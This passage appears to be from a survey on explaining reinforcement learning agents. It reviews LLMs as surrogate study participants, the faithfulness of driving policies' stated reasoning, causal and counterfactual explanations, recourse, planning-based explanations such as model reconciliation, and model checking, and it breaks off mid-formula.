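A language model can also take a participant's place in a user study. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which people had learned from causal or counterfactual explanations. The tasks included predicting whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving and whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Seven language models rated explanations, made predictions and stated their confidence. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. The paper distinguishes reaching the same conclusion about which explanation is better from the stricter requirement of giving the same ratings as people.

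*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) shows how far models can fall short of the stricter standard. It tested them on a game in which players request a sum of money and have to anticipate each other's requests. The models' behaviour was unstable, and their choices were distributed differently from people's. Their stated reasons did not always match their choices, and some of the larger models seemed to misunderstand the simple instructions. The paper suggests that models may have imitated people in earlier experiments partly because they had memorised the published results.

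Researchers who only want to rank explanations don't need models to answer exactly as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, show that a model ranks two explanations correctly whenever

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|,

where μ is the average human score for an explanation and ε is the model's error in estimating it. In one of the human studies they used, people scored 63.6 per cent after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 per cent after causal ones. A model that overestimates both by 10 points still gets the order right. If it overestimates the first by 5 points and the second by 8, it gets 68.6 and 69.4 and reverses the order. Models are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, and least reliable for the close comparisons that are hardest to settle without a study.

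Kenny and colleagues compared 14 models with the results of five human studies. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was highest (0.76) for ratings of how likely people were to watch a recommended film, and lower (0.57) for how well explanations helped people improve a classifier. Two recent Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 on the classifier task, which is the closest to debugging an agent.

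These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five studies compared only three explanations or conditions. Three items can be ranked in six orders, and half of those correlate positively with people's ranking, so a random ranking would appear to agree with people half the time. None of the five studies involved a reinforcement learning agent. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement human studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people.

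*ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier study, shows why these evaluations need a control condition. It used a language model to predict the behaviour of two other language models, with or without one of four kinds of explanation. Averaged over all topics, none of the four improved predictions compared with giving no explanation. Either the explanations contained little useful information or the predictor couldn't use it, and the average doesn't show which. Without the control, readers could easily have mistaken the highest-scoring kind of explanation for a useful one.

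### When an agent gives its own reasons

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, so no separate model has to explain them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines driving policies that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plot the car's path. Such text may improve the driving without showing how the policy chose the path. The paper compares 200 responses from a policy before and after reinforcement learning aimed at better driving. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

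Suppose the policy writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. One test is to edit the tree out of the image. If the car still changes lanes, the stated reason was probably not the cause. If it stays in its lane, the tree affected the decision, but the written reasoning may not have. The policy could have chosen the path directly from the image and separately produced a matching justification.

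To test the text, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the image the same. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and the car still keeps its lane, the text did not control the action. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a direct training target. They instead trained a model, Pinocchio, to check whether the text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the path fits the text. Any policy whose stated reasoning determines its actions should pass these checks, but so would a policy that produces consistent justifications that have no effect on its actions.

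Rewarding a policy for passing the checks raised its consistency by 4 per cent over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. The policy also responded 1.6 times as well to edited scenes with rare events. The response to edited scenes is better evidence than the consistency score because it depends on what the policy does when the scene changes, but it doesn't separate the influence of the text from that of the image.

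The researchers' strict definition of faithful reasoning requires the image to affect the path only through the text. This is a demanding requirement for a driving policy, since "turn right" doesn't specify the curve of the road. Someone deciding whether to believe a stated reason may only need to know that changing the reason changes the manoeuvre, even if the policy still needs the image to steer.

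## What can causal inference add?

Most explanations of agents make causal claims, even without the word "because". One way to look for a cause is to change something and watch the result, for example by editing a fallen tree out of a driving policy's camera image or changing the words "keep lane" to "turn right". Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what such changes can establish and what still depends on assumptions.

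### Three questions about the same agent

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of equations. Each observed variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, and hidden variables stand for everything the model leaves to chance. For a reinforcement learning agent, the two main equations are

action = π(state)

next state = f(state, action, U),

where π is the policy and U is a hidden variable that takes a new random value at every step. In square D2 of the treasure grid, U determines whether the agent slips into a pit.

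*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) separates three kinds of question that a structural causal model can answer. One is about association, or which things occur together, such as how often the agent goes right when the large treasure is on the right. Another is about intervention, or what happens if someone changes something, such as moving the treasure to the left. The modeller answers this second kind by replacing the equation for the treasure's position with a fixed value.

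A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose the agent went right from D2 and slipped into a pit. Would it also have slipped if it had turned back towards C2? To answer this, the modeller works out which values of U fit what happened, changes the action, and runs the equations again with those values.

Each kind of explanation answers one of these questions, usually without stating which.

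| Explanation | Example from the treasure grid | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | Clips of the agent heading for the large treasure | What goes with what |
| Surrogate policy | "If there is a pit to the right, move towards the middle row" | What goes with what in the recorded states |
| Saliency map made by blurring | The large treasure's position scores 0.7 | What happens to the output if someone changes the input |
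| Reward decomposition | Going right is worth +6.48 from the treasure and −0.81 from the pits | What the agent expects to happen if it takes an action |
| Counterfactual state | With a third pit in D2, the agent would have gone left | What the agent would have done in this case |
| Counterfactual outcome | If the agent had gone left, it would have earned 1 | What would have happened in this case |

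Readers easily mistake the surrogate's rule for a prediction of what the agent will do if someone digs a new pit, but the rule only summarises what the agent did in the recorded states. Atrey and colleagues found the same problem with saliency maps when they moved the tunnels in Breakout.

Counterfactual questions about the agent's choice are often easy to answer. If a network always gives the same action for the same state, running it on the altered state shows what the agent would have done. Questions about the outcome are harder because they usually have to account for chance in the environment.

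### From an action to its reward

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built explanations directly from a causal model. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which the player builds an army and attacks an opponent. The model had nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks, allied units and destroyed enemy units. The agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, and attack.

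An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this action influence model, each arrow is also labeled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks influence the number of allied units only when the agent trains a unit. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for every action that can change it. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and a program fits the equations to data recorded during the agent's training.

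To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow more allied units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the explanation includes only the first and last links to avoid overwhelming the reader.

To explain why the agent did not build barracks, the program compares two chains. In the paper's example, the agent has 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units. The program uses the equations to estimate when building barracks would have been the better choice, and the conditions include having 3 depots. It then reports only what differs between the two cases. The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the actual and estimated numbers of depots, 1 and 3, which a reader could have used to test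 the explanation.

The researchers first checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent would act on whichever variable was furthest from its predicted value. The predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57 per cent for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model handled poorly.

They then ran a study with 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of four groups. Participants first watched five short clips of the agent. One group got no explanations. The other three could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, and received a sentence and the relevant part of the graph. Of these, one group got the causal chains, another got more detailed chains, and the third learned only which variable an action was likely to increase. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next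 action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal chains | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.24 |

Participants scored significantly higher with the causal chains than with no explanation or with the relevant variable alone. The detailed chains brought no significant gain. The gain of about 1.2 correct answers out of eight from the causal chains is modest, but many studies of next-move prediction have found none. Participants also rated the causal chains as more complete and satisfying than the relevant variable alone, but not as significantly easier to understand. The differences in trust were not significant.

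Some of the improvement may have come from learning about StarCraft II rather than about the agent. The participants rated their experience with the game at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and the chains contain rules of the game, such as that training units requires barracks. Someone who knows these rules can better predict any sensible player. A comparison group given a short guide to the game would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning about this agent.

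### Learning the graph from data

A hand-drawn graph limits the method to environments that somebody already understands. If the person drawing it leaves out an arrow, more data will not correct the omission. Madumal and colleagues later combined the model with decision trees in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but still relied on experts for the graph.

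Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the arrows instead. (A world model predicts how the environment will respond to an action.) They draw an arrow from one variable to another if a statistical test finds that the first variable's current value helps to predict the second's next value, even when all the other current values are known. This rule is sound if the next values of the variables don't influence each other directly and the list of variables is complete.

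A neural network then learns an equation for each variable, with weights that depend on the action. Dropping the links with low weights gives a separate graph for each action, much like an action influence model. To explain a decision, the program simulates several steps ahead and highlights every path from the action to a reward. In Lunar Lander, the highlighted paths show that firing the engines changes the lander's velocities, which then change its angle and distance from the target.

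To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built a small environment with known causes and some misleading correlations. Their method classified 99.3 per cent of the possible links correctly, compared with 97.0 per cent when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent when using the network's weights without the statistical tests. In StarCraft II, using the weights alone led to absurd claims, such as that the number of supply depots grows simply because time passes.

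The graphs also had gaps. In StarCraft II, workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else, but the program found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money. The researchers concluded that the agent had built too few workers during training for the link to show up. In Lunar Lander, no variable seemed to influence whether the lander came to rest, and the researchers took this as a sign that coming to rest was not important to the policy. That conclusion goes too far, because an agent can value an outcome it rarely reaches. A missing arrow may mean that there is no causal link, that the agent gives the outcome little weight, or that there was too little data to detect the link, and readers can't tell which from the graph alone.

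Most research that combines causality with reinforcement learning is meant to make agents generalise better, rather than to explain them. Yu and colleagues pursued both goals by training agents with the same model that explains them. These agents learned about as well as agents trained with less readable models. An explanation is more likely to describe the agent accurately if it comes from a model used to train the policy than from one fitted afterwards, but the policy is still a separate network and may have learned something different from the model.

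### When the data fit three different answers

Even a complete causal graph with correct probabilities leaves some counterfactual questions open. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and an agent chooses drug A for a patient who is not cured. The graph and probabilities don't determine whether drug B would have cured that patient.

The answer depends on why the drugs fail. Perhaps half of the patients have a treatable form of the disease that responds to both drugs. Perhaps there are two equally common forms, one that responds only to A and one only to B. Or the two drugs' success may depend on unrelated features of the patient. The table gives the share of patients in each situation.

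| Hidden cause | Both work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works | Chance that B would have worked after A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treatable form | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A different form for each drug | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Unrelated features | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In all three cases, A and B each cure 50 per cent of patients. A trial with a million patients would give the same result in every case, because nobody can give one patient only A and also only B under identical conditions. The agent's Q-values don't distinguish the cases either, since they depend only on how often each drug works.

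Probabilities can still narrow down the answer. If B cures 90 per cent of patients, it fails for 10 per cent. Even if all of these are among the 50 per cent for whom A fails, B would have cured 40 of every 50 patients for whom A fails. When A has failed, the chance that B would have worked is therefore between 80 and 100 per cent, whatever the hidden cause.

### What assumptions add

To get a single answer, researchers have to assume something about the hidden cause. The Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag computes the next state as

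next state = the state j with the largest value of log P(j | state, action) + gⱼ,

where the gⱼ are independent random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual question, the program draws values of gⱼ that are compatible with what happened, keeps them and changes the action.

The model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability: the outcome can change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. This rules out some strange answers, such as one where an outcome that the new action makes less likely replaces an outcome whose probability stays the same. For the two drugs that each cure half of all patients, it implies that B would certainly have failed too. If B cures 90 per cent of patients, the chance that it would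 have worked is 80 per cent, the lowest value the data allow. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test the assumption.

They used the model to find faults in a policy for treating sepsis in a simulator. They trained the policy on 1,000 patient records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. The new policy was worse than the one that had produced the records, but standard estimates rated it better, and the average over the counterfactuals was just as misleading. However, the counterfactuals could also be examined for individual patients. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One such case revealed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong, but it was specific enough for a doctor to check against the patient's full record.

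Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used the same model to ask how a whole episode could have gone better with at most k different actions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state s, with r steps and c changes left, it calculates the best achievable return h:

h(s, r, c) = the larger of

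- R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), where a is the action actually taken
- the highest value of R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) over all other actions b

R is the reward, the sums run over all possible next states s′, and P is the counterfactual probability from the Gumbel-max model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their method to records of 73 people in therapy for depression, where the actions were the topics of the sessions. For most patients, the best alternative was only slightly better than what the therapists had done. For one patient, three changes would have improved the outcome by 9.5 per cent on average, mainly by replacing work on thought patterns with work on activities when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist found this sensible. They acknowledge that the usefulness of such explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and suggest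 a study with the therapists.

Researchers can also calculate a range of answers instead of committing to one model. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derived formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all compatible models, then looked for the policy with the highest worst-case value. In a sepsis simulation, that value averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on Gumbel-max. The robust policy was bound to score higher on this measure because it is designed to maximise the worst case. In one of the sepsis episodes they examined, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

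Lally and colleagues' default range also excludes some models. It assumes counterfactual stability, and that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen is no more likely in the counterfactual case. With these assumptions, the conclusion is again that drug B would certainly have failed. Without them, the formulas give a range from 0 to 100 per cent. Users can drop the assumptions, so anyone who reports such a range should state which assumptions it includes.

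A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also accounts for the uncertainty from estimating probabilities with limited data. The table shows the average range for the best policy's return in a grid world, where the correct value is 333.

| Recorded episodes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
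| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data can't reduce the range below 138 points, because the remaining uncertainty is about the hidden causes. The paper also calculates the fewest action changes that would have been enough under every model in the range. In one episode that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent needed two changes to have a better than 60 per cent chance of reaching the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, so a developer relying on it might blame a single action when changing that action alone would not have been enough.

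### Advice that someone can follow

Counterfactual explanations often serve as advice. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know how to get one. Research on algorithmic recourse studies such advice, which must consist of steps the person can take and produce the promised result. Telling applicants that they would have got the loan if they were ten years younger fails the first requirement. Advising them to change something that correlates with repaying loans but doesn't cause repayment may fail the second.

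For agents, many methods look for the smallest change to the state that would change the action. In *RACCER* (2023), Gajcin and Dusparic object that two states can look alike but be many moves apart, or even have no path between them. Their method searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the action the user asked about. It scores each sequence with

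L = αR + βF + γS,

where lower is better. R is the number of actions. F is one minus the probability that the agent would choose this sequence itself. S is one minus the probability that the agent ends up choosing the desired action, estimated by simulating the sequence repeatedly. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

F keeps the explanation close to the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it misrepresents the agent, which normally uses the blue key. In a user study, people understood and predicted agents better with RACCER's explanations than with those of *GANterfactual-RL*, which alters the state directly.

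A newer comparison, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), used an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. All the states that RACCER and its two variants produced were plausible, while 18 per cent of those from *GANterfactual-RL* broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. RACCER has a built-in advantage here because its states come from the simulator, which enforces most of these rules. But RACCER and its variants took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while *GANterfactual-RL* took less than a millisecond once it had trained for more than half a day.

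One variant changes the agent's past actions instead of its future ones. The two approaches suit different users. A passenger may want to know how to make a car turn left next time, while an accident investigator wants to know what should have happened earlier.

Reachability is a good requirement for advice, but it can rule out the most informative explanation. In the treasure grid, the pits and treasures don't move during an episode, and a well-trained agent never goes left from any square it can reach. RACCER therefore couldn't explain why the agent didn't go left at B2. The agent would have gone left if there had been a third pit in D2, and this explains the choice well even though no sequence of moves could create that pit.

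### Showing people what the agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) wanted to help people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. Their agent already has a world model that predicts the next state. They added a reverse world model, trained on the same data in reverse order, that predicts the previous state. If a user wanted a different action, the forward model predicts where that action would have led. The reverse model then generates an image of the state that should have preceded that outcome.

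The researchers tested these images on 70 people with a version of Crafter in which the agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, they altered the environment so that the agent failed or took a detour. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt, and 37 also saw the generated image for each snapshot. All participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

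| What the researchers changed | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Participants who saw the images also reported less mental effort and more satisfaction, and took no longer to answer. The effect on accuracy is among the largest in the field, but the setting was favourable. The researchers trained each agent in a single, unchanging environment and deliberately let it become too dependent on the layout. The images therefore mostly showed the original layout, and participants could find the cause by comparing the two pictures. A control group shown an ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen might have done just as well.

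The images also raised trust in agents that had just failed because someone had moved or removed an object. Whether that trust was justified depends on what people expected the agents to do next. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could use what they learn to steer the agent by rearranging its environment, but they did not test this.

### A claim about the agent or about the world?

The reverse world model learns which states tend to come before others. It does not use the policy, so the generated image may show a state in which the desired action would work but the agent would still choose a different one. Feeding the image back into the policy would reveal this.

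The same distinction applies to causal chains. A causal model of the treasure grid would correctly show that going right leads to the large treasure and its reward, even if the agent had learned only to go right and avoid pits. Moving the treasure would reveal that the chain does not explain this agent, because the agent would still go right. Another test is to keep the grid the same and replace the policy. If the new agent responds to different things but the explanation stays the same, the explanation describes the grid rather than the agent.

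Causal claims are useful for evaluation because they predict the result of a change, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. FAX tests such a prediction when it edits a state to check a sentence in its draft. A simulator makes these tests easy to run and, for some questions, provides a known answer. An experimenter can restore an earlier state, replay the same random numbers with a different action, and see what would have happened in that episode.

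But the answer depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. In a simulator of the two drugs, the code might cure a patient whenever a random number is below 0.5, whichever drug the agent chooses. Drug B would then have failed every time A failed. If the code cured patients on drug B only when the number was above 0.5, B would have succeeded every time A failed. Both programs simulate the cure rates correctly. The replay can fairly test an explanation of what happened in the simulator, but it can't show what would have happened to a real patient.

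### Where the variables come from

All the causal graphs described here start from a list of variables that people chose. StarCraft II provides hundreds of variables, which Yu and colleagues reduced to six because their method could not handle so many. They consider the need for such a list a weakness of their approach. The methods for counterfactual probabilities also need a limited number of distinct states, so Tsirtsis and colleagues divided the severity of depression into five levels.

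The choice of variables affects the answers. In the sepsis example, leaving out glucose made a dangerous policy look safe, and the remaining variables did not reveal the problem. Including every available measurement does not solve this, because the statistical tests then need far more data and the graph becomes too large to read.

The problem is hardest for agents that learn from raw pixels. A single pixel in Breakout is a poor variable because the ball passes through it only occasionally and its colour has no fixed meaning. Objects and their positions are the useful variables, but a program has to extract them first. Yu and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Sergei Volodin that learns a simple causal graph over variables extracted from complex observations, but it explains the environment and gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. Singh and colleagues work directly with images, so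 the viewer has to notice which object differs.

A program that identifies every object correctly may still choose the wrong variables for explaining an agent. In the Breakout experiments, for example, "tunnel" was not quite the variable that affected the network's choices. The network may instead respond to some combination of brightness and position that has no name. In that case, a graph of balls, paddles and bricks could describe the game perfectly and still omit what determines the agent's choices.

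## What can planning and formal verification add?

Automated planning avoids the problem of unnamed variables because a person writes down the variables and rules before the program starts. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it), effects (what becomes true or false afterwards) and usually a cost. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, preferably the one with the lowest total cost.

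*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries blocks and can topple over if it drives with its arm stretched out. The planning model therefore lists a tucked arm as a precondition of the action "move". If someone asks why the robot tucks its arm, a program can look up which later action requires it. A neural network that learned the task by trial and error might also tuck the arm first, but none of its parameters can be read as the rule that moving requires a tucked arm.

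### Questions about a plan

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that people may ask about a plan.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | A later action that depends on this one |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that includes the other action, or evidence that such a plan is no better |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | The scores of both plans on the measure in question |
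| Why can't you do that? | An unmet precondition, or a proof that no plan exists |
| Why do I need to replan now? | A fact the plan relied on that is no longer true |
| Why do I not need to replan? | Evidence that the surprise doesn't affect the rest of the plan |

The answer to the first question can be hard to see when the two actions are far apart. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network needs this change for the evening peak, but can't make it then because demand is too high.

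Fox and colleagues stress that a planning model describes what each action does, but not which one to choose. A program can therefore use the model to work out the consequences of any plan, including one the planner would never choose. A learned policy contains only the choices, and although Q-values score the alternatives, they leave out the steps that lead to each score. The two questions about replanning have no direct equivalent for a learned policy, because it gives an action for every state and has no plan to abandon.

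Later frameworks group the questions differently. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) divides them into questions about unsolvable problems, alternative choices and the quality of plans. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reduces them to "why this plan?" and "why not that one?". In the second question, the user may describe the alternative plan fully or name only one action in it.

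### Trying the user's alternative

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. They classified 151 of these (89.9 per cent) as contrastive, meaning of the form "why A rather than B?". However, the largest group, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a certain action at all. These are contrastive only if people meant "rather than leaving it out".

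To answer such a question, their program turns the user's alternative into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and runs the same planner again. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and can then add more constraints. In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets around a warehouse, and the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare a shelf at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom blocks Jerry's way to the shelf, and the delivery takes 7.5 minutes longer.

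*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that this kind of comparison justifies a plan, because users want to know that the plan is at least as good as what they would have done. The comparison can also show that the planner made a poor choice. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to 12 benchmark problems, some of the new plans were better than the originals, which the planner had not had time to perfect. In 86 of 840 tests, the planner found no plan within the time limit. The user then gets no answer, because running out of time doesn't prove that the alternative is impossible.

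Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to explore a plan, half of them without the highlighted differences and costs. On Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, the median rating was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without it. The reported p-value of about one in ten million fits 160 independent ratings (20 people times eight statements) rather than 20 people, so it overstates the certainty of the result. The study did not test whether anyone understood the plan better.

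This method is the easiest to transfer to learned agents, because a simulator can carry out the user's action and let the policy continue. COViz does this when it makes a car take its second-best action. The agent may then undo the unwanted action and return to its original course, a problem that COViz ran into and that Fox and colleagues had foreseen. They suggest forbidding a return to the state where the user's action was inserted, but the planner may still rejoin its old plan a few steps later.

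Alternative actions are also harder to evaluate with a learned agent. After the action a user suggests, a planner looks for a good way to continue, while a learned policy does whatever it has learned to do, possibly in a state it rarely saw in training. If the episode ends badly, the user can't tell whether the suggested action was bad or the agent handled the resulting situation badly.

### Correcting the user's beliefs

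Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user is mistaken about the facts. Suppose an agent takes nine steps to reach a house across a river because its map shows that the bridge is closed. The user thinks the bridge is open and expected the trip to take five steps.

In model reconciliation, the method that Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, the explanation corrects the user's model of the problem. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan needs explaining when

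C(π, M_user) > C\*(M_user).

In the example, the agent's route takes nine steps, but the shortest route in the user's model takes five. An explanation is complete if it corrects the user's model so that the two numbers are equal. "The bridge is closed" is enough, because the shortest route in the corrected model also takes nine steps. Chakraborti and colleagues search for the smallest complete set of corrections. If the user is also wrong about a fallen tree on a path that no sensible route uses, the explanation doesn't mention the tree. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation in essentially this way.

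However, the smallest explanation may work only because of the user's other mistakes. Suppose there is also a seven-step route through a gate and a tunnel. The gate is open and the tunnel is blocked, but the user believes the gate is locked and the tunnel is clear. After learning about the bridge, the user accepts the detour because they think the gate is locked. If they later find it open, the seven-step route seems possible and the agent's choice looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns. In this example, it would have to mention that the tunnel is blocked.

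Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with maps of a disaster area in a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first study, 22 people explained 12 routes to a teammate who had an outdated map. The 12 people who could give as much information as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to give as little as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. People therefore produce minimal explanations naturally, but mainly when they have a reason to be brief.

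In the second study, 27 people looked at a robot's route on an outdated map and decided whether it was the best route or merely a workable one. They could give up a few points for an explanation, and most of those who did answered correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the right answer was "best", so someone could have got all of those cases right by always answering "best", without reading the corrections. The more informative cases are the four or five maps (the paper gives both numbers) where some people got a partial explanation that could not prove the route was the best. These people generally answered correctly too. The study had no comparison group that was denied explanations.

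An agent can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects, but this can be less efficient. In the same study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain, while the routes that needed no correction had a cost of 16.

Model reconciliation assumes that the program has an accurate model of the user's beliefs, and that the user can find the optimal plan as reliably as the planner. The researchers could guarantee the first condition by handing out the outdated maps, but a program in ordinary use would have to infer its users' beliefs.

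We also can't assume that a learned agent's behaviour is the best available. If the bridge is open and a policy takes the nine-step detour only because it rarely encountered the bridge in training, no true fact will make the detour look best. A search for corrections would then fail, and that failure would be useful to a developer. But the search requires an accurate model of the environment, which many learned agents don't have.

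### Wishes that exclude each other

Users may also want more than any plan can deliver. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that shows which wishes conflict. It computes every minimal conflict, meaning a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, but that some plan could satisfy if any one wish were dropped.

Their example is a delivery task with two trucks, limited fuel, 11 wishes and ten minimal conflicts. One conflict is between keeping the red truck off a certain road and carrying two particular packages in the same truck. A user who asks why the red truck uses that road learns that avoiding it would mean splitting up the packages.

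The first trial had only six participants, all planning researchers. In the larger study that followed, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues collected data from 100 people for each of three tasks: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and directing a Mars rover. Participants chose which wishes the plan had to satisfy, each worth a fixed number of points. They then saw the resulting plan and could try again, for up to 30 minutes. Half of them could also ask why a plan did not satisfy a wish.

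The average score was higher with explanations in all three tasks. The table gives the p-value for the difference, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if explanations had no effect.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | p after 9 minutes | p after 18 minutes | p after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
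| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the Mars rover task, participants who had explanations made faster progress at first, but those without them caught up. Eifler and colleagues think this was partly because participants were unfamiliar with the tool, since returning participants did better on this task than new ones. Yet participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at 6 out of 7 on average in all three tasks, so the ratings did not reflect the uncertain benefit in the rover task.

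Uneven exclusions may account for some of the difference, as in the *GANterfactual-RL* study. The researchers removed people who asked no questions, and only the explanation group could ask any. Of the people without explanations, 14 per cent commented that they wanted to know more about the rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Model reconciliation could answer such questions, but a list of conflicts doesn't.

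The method is hard to transfer to a learned agent. A planner can look for a plan that satisfies any combination of wishes, whereas a trained agent has a single policy. Researchers could record which wishes the policy satisfies together, but two wishes never seen together might still be compatible under another policy. To check by retraining, researchers might need to train an agent for every combination, and 15 wishes have 32,768 combinations.

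### Checking a property of an agent

Model checking, a method from software and hardware verification, examines every state a system can reach to determine whether a property always holds. Fox and colleagues suggest using it to answer the question "Why can't you do that?" by checking whether the agent never reaches the goal. Any exception is a plan for reaching the goal, and if there is none, no such plan exists.

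Such a proof doesn't explain what prevents a solution. Saulières describes a method that Sreedharan and colleagues published in 2019 to explain this. It simplifies the problem, works out which sub-goals any solution would have to achieve, and reports the first one that can't be achieved.

When chance plays a part, a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely an outcome is. In the treasure grid, the property might be "the agent ends up in a pit with probability below 1 per cent". The trained agent passes through D2, where one move in five ends in a pit, so the probability is 20 per cent and the property is false.

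The same calculation can restrict an agent while it acts. A shield is a program that blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s, over the next h steps, as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1),

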